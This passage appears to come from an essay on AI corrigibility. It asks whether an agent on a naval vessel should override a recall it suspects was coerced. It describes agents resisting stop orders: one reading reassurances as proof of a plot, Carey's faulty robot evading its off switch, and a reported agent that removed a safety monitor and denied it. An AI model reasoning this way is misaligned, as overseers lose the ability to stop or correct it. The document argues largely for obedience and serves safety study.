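Before the vessel sails, while nobody is threatening her, the commander can decide what will count as a valid recall, how she will signal that she is not free, and which orders the vessel should ignore no matter who sends them. The agent then only has to recognise a code, count approvals or read what an order tells it to do, without having to work out her state of mind.

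### Authentication

The strongest common form of authentication is a digital signature. The commander keeps a private key, a long secret number usually stored in a small hardware device. Her software combines the key with the text of an order to produce the signature. The vessel uses a matching public key to check that the signature was made with the commander's key and that exact text. Changing one word of the order makes the check fail. A thief could still record an old recall order and resend it, so the signed text also needs a serial number that the vessel will accept only once.

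A valid signature, like the correct code, does not show that the commander acted freely. Stronger authentication may even make coercion more likely, because a thief who can no longer copy the key has to threaten the person who holds it.

The signature check still removes one source of doubt. If the signature fails, the vessel can reject the order on grounds that any other officer could verify. If it passes, the agent can largely stop worrying about impostors, though experiments would have to test whether real AI agents behave that way. However, a commander who has lost her device can't prove that a genuine recall is hers.

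### Duress codes

A duress code lets the principal report the coercion herself. Some burglar alarms accept two codes. Both switch off the siren, but one also silently calls for help. The patrol vessel's commander could likewise have an ordinary recall code and another that means "someone is forcing me to send this". The vessel would then learn of the threat from the person best placed to know, instead of having to judge the strain in her voice.

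A duress code also makes the ordinary code more informative. Suppose a threatened commander manages to use the duress code four times in five, and an unthreatened one never uses it by accident. The vessel is already 90% sure of a threat when a recall arrives with the ordinary code. Only one threatened commander in five would have sent that code, so the odds of a threat fall from 9:1 to 1.8:1, or 64%. That is below the override threshold of 5/6 (83%), so the vessel should go home.

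A captor who knows about the system can demand both codes, or threaten to punish the commander if anything unexpected happens. If the vessel responds to a duress code by staying in the strait, a captor with a lookout on the shore will know that the commander gave it. A safer response is to start for home as ordered while alerting another officer, who can decide whether to send the vessel back. A bank's silent alarm protects the cashier in the same way, because the robber sees nothing unusual. The commander should choose the response beforehand, since she bears much of the risk.

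The people who receive the signal also have to believe it. In March 1942, German counterintelligence captured Huub Lauwers, a Dutch radio operator working for Britain's Special Operations Executive, and made him transmit to London. Lauwers left the required security check out of his messages to show that he was not free. London ignored the omission and kept sending agents, whom the Germans arrested. An agent that treats a duress code as one more clue to weigh against its own theory could make the same mistake.

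### Approval by several people

If a recall needs several officers' approval, a coercer has to threaten each of them. In the earlier example, an empty strait was worth 100 to a smuggling gang, and threatening one officer cost it 30. If each further threat costs the same, the gang gains 70 when one officer can recall the vessel, 40 when it takes two and 10 when it takes three. When it takes four, the gang loses 20, so the threats are no longer worth making. Each additional threat also gives another person a chance to raise the alarm.

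The same requirement makes a genuine recall easier to block. If a recall needs *m* approvals from *n* officers, a coercer must threaten *m* of them to force one and *n* − *m* + 1 to prevent one. The two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so making either kind of attack harder makes the other easier. Officers may also be asleep or out of contact. The table assumes three officers, each of whom the system can reach 90% of the time, independently of the others.

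| Approvals needed | Officers to threaten to force a recall | Officers to threaten to block a recall | Chance that enough officers are reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 | 99.9% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 97.2% |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 | 72.9% |

Requiring approval from two out of three officers is a reasonable compromise for bringing the vessel home. One officer's order should probably be enough for a safe halt, because the navy may need to stop a malfunctioning vessel within minutes. The navy could then require a second approval before the vessel leaves the area or hands anything over. A captor who controls one officer could still interrupt the patrol, but he could not send the vessel where he wanted.

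The protection depends on the officers forming separate judgements. A captor can make the commander tell her colleague that the engine is failing, and the colleague will approve the recall freely but on false information. A colleague who approves whatever the commander sends provides no check either.

### Standing rules to ignore orders to surrender

Some governments have gone further and told people in advance to ignore a class of orders. On 9 April 1940, the day Germany invaded Norway, the Norwegian fascist leader Vidkun Quisling announced on the radio that he had formed a government and called for an end to resistance. In a royal directive of 10 June 1949, Norway instructed its officers to resist an armed attack without waiting for orders and to disregard orders to surrender.

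In 2018, the Swedish Civil Contingencies Agency sent every household a booklet, *If Crisis or War Comes*, that included the sentence "All information to the effect that resistance is to cease is false." Swedish authorities had given a similar warning in 1943, and the agency kept the rule, in shorter form, in the booklet's 2024 edition. The sentence is mainly a commitment by the government never to send such a message, so anyone who receives one can treat it as false without asking whether an enemy forged it or forced a minister to read it out.

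Following these rules resembles overriding an order, since a Norwegian officer who follows the directive keeps fighting despite a later order to surrender. But the government chose that rule while it was free, whereas the patrol vessel's agent would have to make its own exception after the recall arrived. The officer applies the rule by checking what the order tells him to do, so two officers who disagree about whether a minister sounded frightened can still agree that he told them to surrender. Because the rule is public, it can also deter threats, which an agent's private suspicion cannot.

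The drawback is that people will also ignore a genuine decision to stop fighting. Norway made such a decision in June 1940, when its high command agreed to end the fighting on the mainland after Allied forces had withdrawn. A government that wants to keep that option must allow an exception, such as a message confirmed by a second authority, but an enemy can try to exploit any exception.

The earlier figures for the patrol, 4 for staying and 8 for deferring to a free commander, show when this price is worth paying. Let *t* be the chance, judged before the vessel sails, that someone will threaten her during the patrol and make her recall it. A vessel that always obeys can expect 8(1 − *t*), since a coerced recall brings it home for 0. One that ignores every recall can expect 4. Ignoring recalls is therefore the better policy only if

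4 > 8(1 − *t*), or *t* > 1/2.

Few commanders on peacetime patrol face a better-than-even chance of being threatened, so a blanket rule that the vessel ignore recalls would do more harm than good. The case is different for a country under invasion, because its enemy has every reason to send false surrender messages and its government may have decided not to surrender under any conditions it can foresee. A patrol commander could use a narrower rule, such as having the vessel ignore recalls only during the two days when a convoy passes through the strait. But she could not recall it during those days even if a new minefield put it in danger.

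### Refusing an unlawful act

Military law already allows some disobedience, also based mainly on what an order requires. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court, someone who commits a crime within the court's jurisdiction on a superior's orders remains responsible unless he had a legal duty to obey, he did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. Under the US *Manual for Courts-Martial*, an order to perform a military duty is presumed lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime.

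What the subordinate knew matters legally, but he does not have to determine why his commander gave the order. An order to shoot prisoners is unlawful whether the commander gives it from cruelty, by mistake or because someone is holding her children hostage. Another officer can read the order and reach the same conclusion, and a court can review it years later.

This makes a content rule useful against many of the worst coerced orders. If a captor forces the commander to order the vessel to fire on a ferry, the agent can refuse because of the act itself. The navy can add its own prohibitions, such as the ban on handing over sensor records. An agent that follows such a rule will also refuse when the commander is acting freely, as the navy intends.

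An order to return to port will almost never fail the test, because sailing home is ordinary and lawful. An agent that calls it harmful is usually relying on its theory about why the commander gave the order. The argument from authority has the same problem, because it also requires the agent to establish that the order was coerced.

The law on unlawful orders mainly protects people who refuse to act, rather than people who carry on after being told to stop. It protects a soldier who refuses to shoot prisoners, but it does not let him continue an operation that his commander has called off. Wrongly refusing to hand over records also does little more than delay the transfer, since the commander can explain herself or find a second officer to approve it, but neither remedy may work on a vessel that wrongly carries on.

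An order can also contain both kinds of instruction. For example, "Return to port and take the boarding party's leader with you" requires the vessel to end its patrol and to carry an unknown passenger. The agent can refuse the passenger and still return to port. It should not use the objectionable half of the order as a reason to continue its patrol.

Stopping can occasionally do harm. Suppose the recall arrives while the vessel is rescuing people from a capsized boat. The law of the sea requires a ship's master to help people in danger of drowning, and an order to abandon them could be manifestly unlawful, so there is a case for finishing the rescue before the vessel turns for home. Thorstad, who makes the duty to shut down depend on circumstances, can easily allow this exception. Other officers can see the people in the water through the agent's cameras, and the exception ends when the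 last survivor is aboard, whereas an exception for a threatened commander has no such visible end.

### What developers tell their models about stop orders

AI companies have to make this choice for systems that millions of people use. One reason for writing explicit rules, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), is that a model can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction, and rarely knows the user's full situation or what safeguards exist elsewhere. The patrol vessel is in a similar position, since it does not know whether the navy has already learned of the threat and sent help. Specific rules replace many separate judgements and make behaviour more predictable. OpenAI also accepts that rules cannot cover everything, and that more autonomous systems will increasingly need good judgement.

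Under an earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a later instruction replaced an earlier one from a source with the same authority, which would favour the recall. But an instruction also stopped applying if the model suspected it was mistaken. A coerced order is not a mistaken one, though an agent that wanted to finish its patrol might stretch "mistaken" to cover a recall it believed was coerced. OpenAI also told the model to default to inaction when two of its most fundamental rules conflicted, but for a ship in a busy strait, it is not obvious whether inaction means stopping the engines or leaving them running.

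OpenAI's Model Spec revision of 29 October 2026 deals with stop orders more directly. A Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), describes a new root-level principle, which no instruction in a conversation can override. The model must remain corrigible. It must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or shut it down, and pause or stop when they tell it to. OpenAI also wants the model to recognise that its judgement can be wrong even when it is confident, and not to put that judgement above the legitimate decisions of the people responsible for governing it. It may not hide relevant information, obstruct correction or evade monitoring, even indirectly. If it disagrees with a decision, it should raise the matter through a proper channel where one exists. The August 2026 version already forbade models to make escaping shutdown their aim, but it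 had no separate principle on supporting oversight.

Under this principle, a vessel that was 90% sure of a threat should sail home and report its suspicion to another officer. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may consider what a person would think after reflection and raise that with her, but it should not treat its prediction as a decision she has already made. An approval-directed vessel would do this if it stayed because it expected its commander to approve later.

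The words "authorised" and "legitimate" are still open to interpretation. A threatened commander keeps her authority, but an agent might reason that a captor's decision is not legitimate and so does not bind the agent. The clause about confidence makes this reading less plausible but does not rule it out. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and do not teach the model what to do in hard cases. One way to address this would be to add a worked example of a coerced stop order.

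The principle also limits which advance arrangements a customer could give such a model. Nobody can override a root-level rule in a conversation, so a navy could not simply tell the model to ignore every recall, as Sweden tells its citizens to ignore every call to surrender. Such an instruction would leave nobody able to stop the vessel. The navy could probably still require two officers to approve a recall, since that settles who is authorised to give one, and those officers could always stop the vessel.

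Microsoft takes a similar position in its draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. The 37-page document, released in September 2026, is meant to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), Microsoft ranks human control above an AI's capability, autonomy and task completion. Its models must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules, so an unfinished patrol would be an acceptable result for the patrol vessel.

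Neither company can yet promise this behaviour. When Microsoft published its draft, it had not used the draft in training. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. A week before revising the Spec, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

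### Who may stop a system, and who may restart it

A rule that the model must obey authorised stop orders leaves other people to decide who is authorised and what happens after a stop. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) argues that lawmakers have neglected these decisions. Perez treats stopping as an institutional practice of which the red button is only one part. A legal system has to settle what people can technically interrupt, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so and whose knowledge counts. On the patrol vessel, the contested question is whose knowledge counts, and the navy has to decide whether the agent's suspicion is a ground for refusing a recall or only information for another officer.

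Perez's simplest example is the stop button beside an escalator. Anyone may press it without permission, and the escalator stops at once. A person can press it for no good reason, and the sudden halt can injure riders, but failing to press it can be worse. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his clothing tightened around his throat. People walked past for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. Requiring proof of a good reason before the button worked would prevent some needless stops, but it would also delay urgent ones. A coerced recall is one kind of unjustified stop, and a vessel that questions every recall to catch the coerced ones also delays its response to urgent recalls.

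AI systems make the problem harder because several parties may control different components, and stopping one component can leave the rest running. Perez collected about 1,400 incidents of AI harm and had two language models from different laboratories code them under a protocol fixed in advance. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, nobody had stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible in principle, agentic systems mostly lacked a technical means of stopping them, while informational, economic and societal harms mostly lacked a legal or institutional one. These figures suggest that harmful systems often go unstopped, which is a reason for caution about giving agents new grounds to continue. They do not measure how often anyone gives a stop order under threat.

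The law offers little guidance on stopping AI systems. Perez examined 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. None of the 40 fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may start again.

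Rules for restarting could remove much of the harm that coerced stop orders do. Perez describes one such restart from June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models and the company withdrew them from everyone. Anthropic restored access in stages after training a classifier to block the safeguard bypass that had prompted the order. A navy could plan a similar process for its vessel. On receiving a valid recall, the agent would leave its station and send its log, including the suspicious radio traffic, to a duty officer the commander does not control. That officer would have an hour to contact the commander by another route and could then order the vessel back. A coerced recall would then make the navy lose a few hours of watching instead of a week. If raiders needed only those few hours, the navy would have to keep a second vessel ready.

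## How often a belief that an order is coerced would be right

A duty officer who reads the vessel's log has to decide how seriously to take its suspicion that an order was coerced, and a vessel acting alone has to decide how seriously to take its own suspicion. How likely the suspicion is to be right depends on both how common coerced orders are and how good the agent is at spotting them.

### Rare threats and false alarms

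Suppose one order in 1,000 is coerced, and the agent flags 95% of coerced orders and 5% of the rest as coerced. Out of 100,000 orders, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 coerced ones and wrongly flag 4,995 of the other 99,900. Its belief that an order is coerced would therefore be right 95 times out of 5,090, or about 1.9% of the time.

On the first set of figures for the patrol, the vessel should override a recall only when the chance of coercion exceeds 5/6, because ignoring a free recall is five times as bad as obeying a coerced one. Correct alarms must therefore outnumber false ones by more than five to one. With 95 correct alarms, the agent must raise fewer than 19 false ones among the 99,900 free orders, which is a false-alarm rate below about 0.019%.

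The same calculation works for any base rate if we write it in odds:

odds of coercion after an alarm = odds before it × (share of coerced orders flagged ÷ share of free orders flagged).

The ratio in brackets measures how strong the alarm is as evidence. Here it is 95 ÷ 5 = 19, which raises the odds from 1:999 to 19:999. To raise them to 5:1, the ratio would have to be 4,995.

If one order in 20 is coerced, as might be true during a coup, a much weaker detector is good enough. Out of 100,000 orders, 5,000 are coerced, and the agent flags 4,750 of them. It can then raise up to 950 false alarms among the 95,000 free orders, or 1%, and still be good enough. This supports those who would have the vessel disobey, since a detector far too unreliable for peacetime could justify holding station during a coup.

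They can also object that one in 1,000 is the wrong starting point, because captors want recalls and have little use for routine orders. If, as before, a threat occurs on one day in 1,000 and a free recall on one day in 100, about one recall in 11 is coerced. An alarm from the original detector would then be right about 66% of the time, which is still below 5/6, but the false-alarm rate would need to fall only to 1.9% to reach 5/6.

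But the agent has to know which base rate applies. If it believes a coup is under way and uses a detector with 1% false alarms, it will put the chance of coercion at 83% after an alarm. If there is actually no coup and only one order in 1,000 is coerced, the alarm will be right about 9% of the time. The navy usually knows more than a ship at sea about whether plotters are seizing its officers, so it should be the one to declare such an emergency.

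Even a weak alarm can justify a report. If a needless report does 0.05 units of harm on the patrol's scale and a useful one prevents 4, reporting is worthwhile once the chance of coercion exceeds 0.05/4.05, or 1.2%. An alarm that is right 1.9% of the time meets that threshold, though it is far too unreliable to justify an override.

### Signs of coercion and their ordinary causes

The vessel's evidence was a strained voice, a missing explanation and some radio traffic. A commander who is hurried, frightened or has changed her mind could produce the same signs.

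| Sign | Under threat | Without a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Strained voice | She fears her captor | She fears for the vessel, or has not slept |
| No reason given | The captor has forbidden it | She is in a hurry, or the reason is secret |
| Sudden reversal | The captor wants the strait empty | She has learned of a minefield |
| A stranger mentions her family on the radio | He is threatening them | He knows them, or wants the vessel to suspect a threat |

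Several signs of coercion may be weaker evidence than they seem if they tend to occur together. Suppose the commander sounds strained and gives no reason in 80% of coerced recalls and in the 40% of uncoerced recalls that come in an emergency, and that all other recalls show neither sign. Either sign alone doubles the odds of coercion. An agent that treats the two as independent will multiply the odds by four when it sees both, but because they always occur together, seeing both only doubles the odds.

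Better evidence would be something that rarely happens without a threat, such as a duress code or a neighbour's report of armed men at the commander's house. This evidence comes from her situation and depends little on how she sounds, and another officer can check it.

### How well people detect lies and false confessions

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined experiments from 206 documents in which 24,483 judges, without training or equipment, tried to tell from strangers' words and manner whether they were lying. The judges were right 54% of the time, while guessing would usually have scored 50%. They recognised 47% of lies and mistook 39% of truths for lies, so when a judge called a statement a lie, the odds that it was one were only about 1.2 times what they had been before the judgement.

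Detecting coercion differs from detecting lies, because a coerced recall order is not a false statement. But a threatened commander who insists that all is well is lying, and the vessel would be looking for similar signs. Its long service under her should help a little. In studies of lie detection, people who had already seen a speaker correctly judged whether the speaker was lying 55.9% of the time, compared with 52.3% for people who had not. Police officers, judges and other supposed experts did no better than laypeople when both groups assessed the same statements.

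Bond and DePaulo also found that people with a strong motive to be believed looked more deceptive whether or not they were lying. A commander who urgently needs her vessel out of a minefield has such a motive. The effect appeared when judges could see the speakers but not when they could only hear them, so it applies more to video messages than to the voice recording in the example.

False confessions are closer to coerced orders, because police pressure produces many of them. In *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One* (Kassin, Meissner and Norwick, 2005), male prisoners in Massachusetts confessed on tape to their own crimes and also made up confessions to crimes that other prisoners had committed. The researchers chose ten confessions, five true and five false, each from a different man, and played them to 61 students and 57 police investigators, some on video and some as sound only.

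Overall accuracy was 53.9%. The students scored 58.8% and the investigators 48.3%, yet the investigators were more confident, rating their certainty at 7.35 out of 10 versus the students' 6.21. The investigators believed 67% of the false confessions. They doubted true confessions slightly more often than false ones, so their doubt was, if anything, weak evidence that a confession was true. Across both groups, more confident people tended to be less accurate.

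Investigators may have favoured guilt because they expect most confessions to be true. In a second experiment, Kassin and colleagues told 21 students and 20 investigators that exactly half the confessions were false. Knowing this removed the investigators' bias towards guilt, but neither group told true confessions from false ones significantly better than chance, and the investigators were still more confident than the students.

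The prisoners invented their false confessions on request, so the experiments did not test coercion. Kassin and colleagues suggest that real false confessions may be harder to recognise, since suspects have often rehearsed them over hours of interrogation. They also suggest that observers might judge more accurately if they could see how the police obtained the confession. If so, an agent with direct evidence of a threat would be more likely to be right about coercion.

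But evidence of pressure does not prove that the result is false. Russano, Meissner and colleagues (2005), in *Investigating true and false confessions within a novel experimental paradigm*, found that two police tactics, playing down the seriousness of an offence and offering a deal, made both guilty and innocent people more likely to confess. Likewise, a vessel that has proof of a threat may still not know whether its commander would have recalled it anyway.

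### How well AI models detect lies and coercion

Language models have so far done little better than people. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model's best accuracy was 57.7%, on statements about how people felt about their friends. In one set of results, it caught 85.8% of lies but recognised only 19.5% of truths. When a model judges true statements to be lies almost as often as it catches real lies, its judgement that someone is lying is almost no evidence that they are.

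The same two researchers then tested whether a theory of lying would help models detect lies. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026), GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash judged 700 statements from hotel reviews, court trials, interviews about cheating and opinions of friends. Each model judged every statement under each of seven theories, with and without passages from the research behind the theory, for a total of 39,200 judgments. Accuracy was 54.5% with the passages and 54.6% without them.

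How suspicious the models were depended heavily on the choice of theory. They called 32% of statements true under a theory based on looking for details an investigator could verify, and 88% under one in which honesty is the normal case. Accuracy varied only from 51% to 59%. Instructing the patrol vessel to watch for coercion could similarly make it raise more alarms without making it better at telling coerced orders from free ones.

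Software trained to detect lies does better. In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) combined results from 3,653 models and found an average accuracy of 74.4% when half the statements were lies. They argue that such software is the best method available because it beats unaided human judgment and can handle far more statements than people can. But when nine in ten statements were of one kind, either true or lies, the average model scored 83.6%, less than the 90% it would have scored by always guessing the more common kind. Similarly, if 999 orders in 1,000 are given freely, an agent that never suspects coercion is right 99.9% of the time.

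The table applies these error rates to coerced orders, which none of the studies tested. It assumes the trained software makes both kinds of error equally often. The language models' rates are calculated from their overall accuracy and how often they called statements true.

| Who or what is judging | Lies or false confessions flagged | True statements flagged | Alarm right if 1 order in 1,000 is coerced | Alarm right if 1 in 20 is coerced |
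|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent in the first example (coerced and free orders) | 95% | 5% | 1.9% | 50% |
| People judging strangers | 47% | 39% | 0.12% | 6% |
| Police investigators judging confessions | 33% | 36% | 0.09% | 5% |
| Four language models, 2026 | 46% | 37% | 0.12% | 6% |
| Software trained to detect lies | 74% | 26% | 0.29% | 13% |

Even at the base rate of a coup, none of these judges comes close to 5/6.

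A test that dealt more directly with coercion found errors in both directions. In *PRISON*, a 2025 study of criminal behaviour by language models, GPT-4o labelled sentences from criminals' dialogue, and two trained people checked its labels. The study reports that GPT-4o often labelled blunt instructions as psychological manipulation, including an instruction to an accomplice to come out from behind some drapes when the phone rang. It also often missed coercion that the speaker only implied. A vessel with both faults could mistake a curt recall for a captor's order and overlook a captor who spoke politely.

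### Faked signs of coercion

If signs of coercion can cancel an order, an enemy can block a genuine recall by faking them. He would do this when he wants the vessel to stay where it is, perhaps so he can capture it. He would need the commander's code to send a false recall, but he might not need any secret to make her look threatened. The vessel would still receive her orders but would ignore them out of loyalty to her.

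Suppose one order in 20 is coerced and the agent just meets the threshold, flagging 95% of coerced orders and 1% of free ones. If an enemy then fakes signs of a threat on one free order in 100, the false-alarm rate roughly doubles to 2%, and the chance that an alarm is right falls from 83% to about 72%. If real captors also learn to hide the signs half the time, that chance falls to about 56%. The detector's earlier test results no longer describe how well it works, even though the detector itself has not changed.

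Experiments confirm that detectors are vulnerable to this kind of adaptation. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025), rewriting statements lowered a fine-tuned language model's accuracy from 78% to 71%. The share of lies it caught fell from 80% to 65%. The rewriting did not affect a simpler model that counted words, but that model's accuracy was only 64%.

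A duress code is harder to fake because it depends on a secret. The navy could also keep its list of suspicious signs secret, but the policy would then be less of a deterrent, and an enemy might still guess that a strained voice was on the list.

### Errors in the agent's model

An agent can also misjudge an order because its designers made a mistake. Carey (2017) works through an example in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the formal model behind assistance games.

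A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which value the risky action has, and the robot tries to learn it from her orders. In 10% of cases, the programmers have put a plus sign where there should be a minus, so the robot values the −50 outcome at +54 and does not suspect an error. Because 2 and 54 are both more than 1, the faulty robot always takes the risky action, whatever the human orders and however well it has understood her.

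The risky action is harmful in half of those cases, so the robot loses 50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers the expected result by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the remaining 95% of cases cannot make up the loss. An off switch that the robot may ignore does not help, because the robot expects at least 2 from carrying on and 0 from shutting down.

The result improves if the programmers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order. The human can then order the safe action first and a shutdown second. A working robot takes the safe action, and the result is 1. A faulty one starts the risky action but stops when she orders the shutdown, and the result is 0. The expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. This protection disappears if the robot can avoid the situation in which the shutdown order works.

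Carey therefore wants shutdown to depend on a small module that programmers can verify, and that works even if they have made serious mistakes elsewhere. An exception for coerced orders would defeat this purpose, because the module would first have to determine whether the commander was under threat. That requires a model of her habits, her enemies and her reasons for recalling a vessel, and an error in that model could disable the switch.

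Milli and colleagues simulated a less dramatic error, in which the robot considers too few or too many of the things the human might care about. Their simulated human gave orders in a series of independent rounds, each with ten possible actions. She usually cared about ten features of those actions, and the robot estimated how much weight she gave each one. A robot missing some of the features disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot with extra features erred towards obedience and eventually learned to ignore the extras. Designers who are unsure what matters to a commander should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

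Milli and colleagues also simulated a way to detect missing features. The robot starts by obeying every order for a trial period (ten orders in the experiment). For each of those orders, it then estimates the human's preferences from that order alone and checks whether it would have obeyed. With the estimation method they used, a robot with a complete list of features should nearly always pass, because almost any order is the best choice under some set of preferences. A robot that fails too often keeps obeying every order. Robots with missing features did better with this check, and robots with complete lists did no worse.

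An order can show that the vessel's model of what its commander wants is incomplete. Suppose the vessel rates three routes home only by length and fuel use, and the middle route is exactly halfway between the others on both. No weighting of the two, even one that favors longer routes or higher fuel use, makes the middle route the single best choice, because its score is always halfway between the other two. If the commander orders it anyway, perhaps because the other routes are mined, she must care about something the model leaves out.

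An agent inclined to suspect coercion might attribute a puzzling order to a captor, when the cause could be a gap in its model of what the person wants. Which explanation is more likely depends on how common each is. If gaps in the model produce a puzzling order on one day in 50 and threats do so on one day in 1,000, a gap is 20 times as likely to be the cause. Milli and colleagues' check is sensible here because it makes the robot more obedient when its model fails.

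The check can miss faults. If there are no mines during the trial period, the commander may never give an order that shows that the model omits them. Carey describes a robot that confuses two actions, one better and one worse, and always performs the worse one. It passes the check because it appears to predict the human's orders perfectly, and it continues to perform the worse action afterward. If the better action were shutting down, the robot would never obey a shutdown order. A vessel whose software confused "halt" with "slow down" could fail in the same way.

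### Whether a more capable agent would do better

Much of this evidence comes from students, police officers and models weaker than the best of late 2026. A more capable agent could avoid some of their errors. It could account for base rates, recognise when two signs have the same cause, learn how its commander sounds when she is tired, and look for evidence that another officer could confirm. It might also notice more gaps in its own model.

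The improvement may not come automatically. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) found that reasoning models were less inclined than other models to assume that people were telling the truth, but more inclined than humans. Several advanced models of the time recognised truths well and lies poorly. In the studies Loconte and colleagues reviewed, large language models did slightly worse than simpler statistical methods, perhaps because researchers had mostly prompted them without training them for the task. Loconte and colleagues blame the accuracy ceiling largely on poor data. Only 12% of the reports used statements whose truth the researchers could verify. Better data might raise the ceiling, though a navy would struggle to collect many verified examples of coerced recalls.

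Other problems would remain however well the agent reasoned. If a threatened commander and a hurried one send the same message, the agent cannot tell from the message alone which one sent it. An enemy can adapt to a better detector, and may have a capable AI system to help. When threats are rare and the signs ambiguous, an agent that reasons well will usually conclude that its commander is probably not being coerced, so it should disobey less often than a careless agent.

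Intelligence also doesn't correct a goal that the agent has no reason to doubt. Carey's faulty robot acts wrongly even if it learns exactly what the human knows, because it uses that knowledge to pursue the wrong reward. A more capable version would be better at getting around its off switch.

A sufficiently capable agent might still reach 5/6 in some cases and be right to do so, but the navy would need evidence of this before relying on it. To be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below 0.019%, the navy would have to test the agent on nearly 16,000 free recalls without a false alarm. During a coup, a 1% rate would be low enough, and about 300 such recalls would be enough to show it. Simulations could supply enough recalls for either test, but the results would hold at sea only if the simulated commanders behaved like real ones in an emergency.

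## How such a belief can resist correction

Once the vessel is at sea, its commander can correct a false alarm only by sending it messages. This works if reassuring messages make the agent less suspicious, but an agent that already suspects a threat can interpret each message as further evidence of that threat.

### How reassurance can increase suspicion

Suppose the recall leaves the agent 67% sure (odds of 2 to 1) that someone is threatening its commander. The agent needs odds of 5 to 1 to override the recall, so it asks for confirmation. It gets three reassuring replies and raises the odds by half after each one.

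| What the vessel receives | How the agent explains it | Odds of coercion | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recall | Someone may be threatening the commander | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| The commander repeats the recall | Her captor is putting more pressure on her | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Her deputy confirms that she is safe and wants the vessel back | The plotters control the deputy too | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |
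| Headquarters sends a valid code that only it holds | The plotters have stolen the code | 6.75 to 1 | 87% |

The agent has now passed its threshold for disobeying, so it holds its station. It would have gone home if nobody had answered. Each of its explanations is possible, and AI agents in tests have also called valid codes stolen. But the commander can no longer correct the agent, because everything she and her colleagues do to reassure it makes it more certain of a plot. This differs from the problem of fully updated deference, in which an agent stops listening because it thinks it has nothing left to learn. This agent still listens but draws the wrong conclusion from what it hears.

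Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese army lieutenant, explained away messages for almost 29 years, though he suspected forgery rather than coercion. According to the US National Archives' *Onoda of the Jungle* (2023), he went to Lubang Island in the Philippines late in the Second World War under orders never to surrender. History Hit's *Hiroo Onoda* recounts that in October 1945 he saw a leaflet announcing Japan's surrender and dismissed it as a fake. One of his three companions walked away in 1949 and surrendered the next year, which made the others more careful. In 1952, aircraft dropped letters and photographs from their families, but the men concluded that this was a trick, according to Rare Historical Photos.

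### Kripke's dogmatism paradox

In 1972, the philosopher Saul Kripke gave a lecture on a puzzle about this kind of reasoning. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* gives the version that Gilbert Harman published a year later, which runs roughly as follows:

1. I know that something is true.
2. Any evidence against it is therefore evidence against a truth, and so is misleading.
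3. I should disregard evidence that I know is misleading.
4. I may therefore disregard any future evidence against what I know.

Each step looks sound, but the conclusion is absurd. In the encyclopedia's example, a man knows his car is in the car park. His reliable colleague Doug reports seeing a car just like it towed away. The man decides Doug's report must be misleading. By the same reasoning, he can dismiss a call from the towing company and even his own failure to find the car.

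Harman answered that new evidence can destroy the knowledge on which the argument rests, and most philosophers in the field accepted this. The man knew where his car was until Doug spoke. Afterwards he may no longer know, and if he doesn't, he also no longer knows that Doug's report is misleading. Kelly restates this in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* by saying that the man never has the contrary evidence and is justified in dismissing it at the same time.

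The vessel's agent makes the same mistake with the deputy's message. The deputy can be part of a plot only if there is a plot, and the message is evidence about whether there is one. The agent should first work out how much the message lowers the chance of a plot, and then interpret the message in light of whatever suspicion remains. Instead, it interprets the message using its earlier confidence in a plot. It has less excuse than Kripke's dogmatist, who began with knowledge, because it was only 67% sure. It also counts contrary evidence as support, whereas the dogmatist only ignores it.

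Kelly points out that dogmatism makes a person's beliefs depend on which evidence came first. Someone who consults two equally reliable authorities who disagree will believe the one they consulted first, even if they chose that one only because the office was nearer. In the vessel's case, a dogmatic agent that heard the threatening radio traffic at ten would dismiss the deputy's later report that the commander was safe. If the deputy had told it this at breakfast, it would have dismissed the radio traffic instead.

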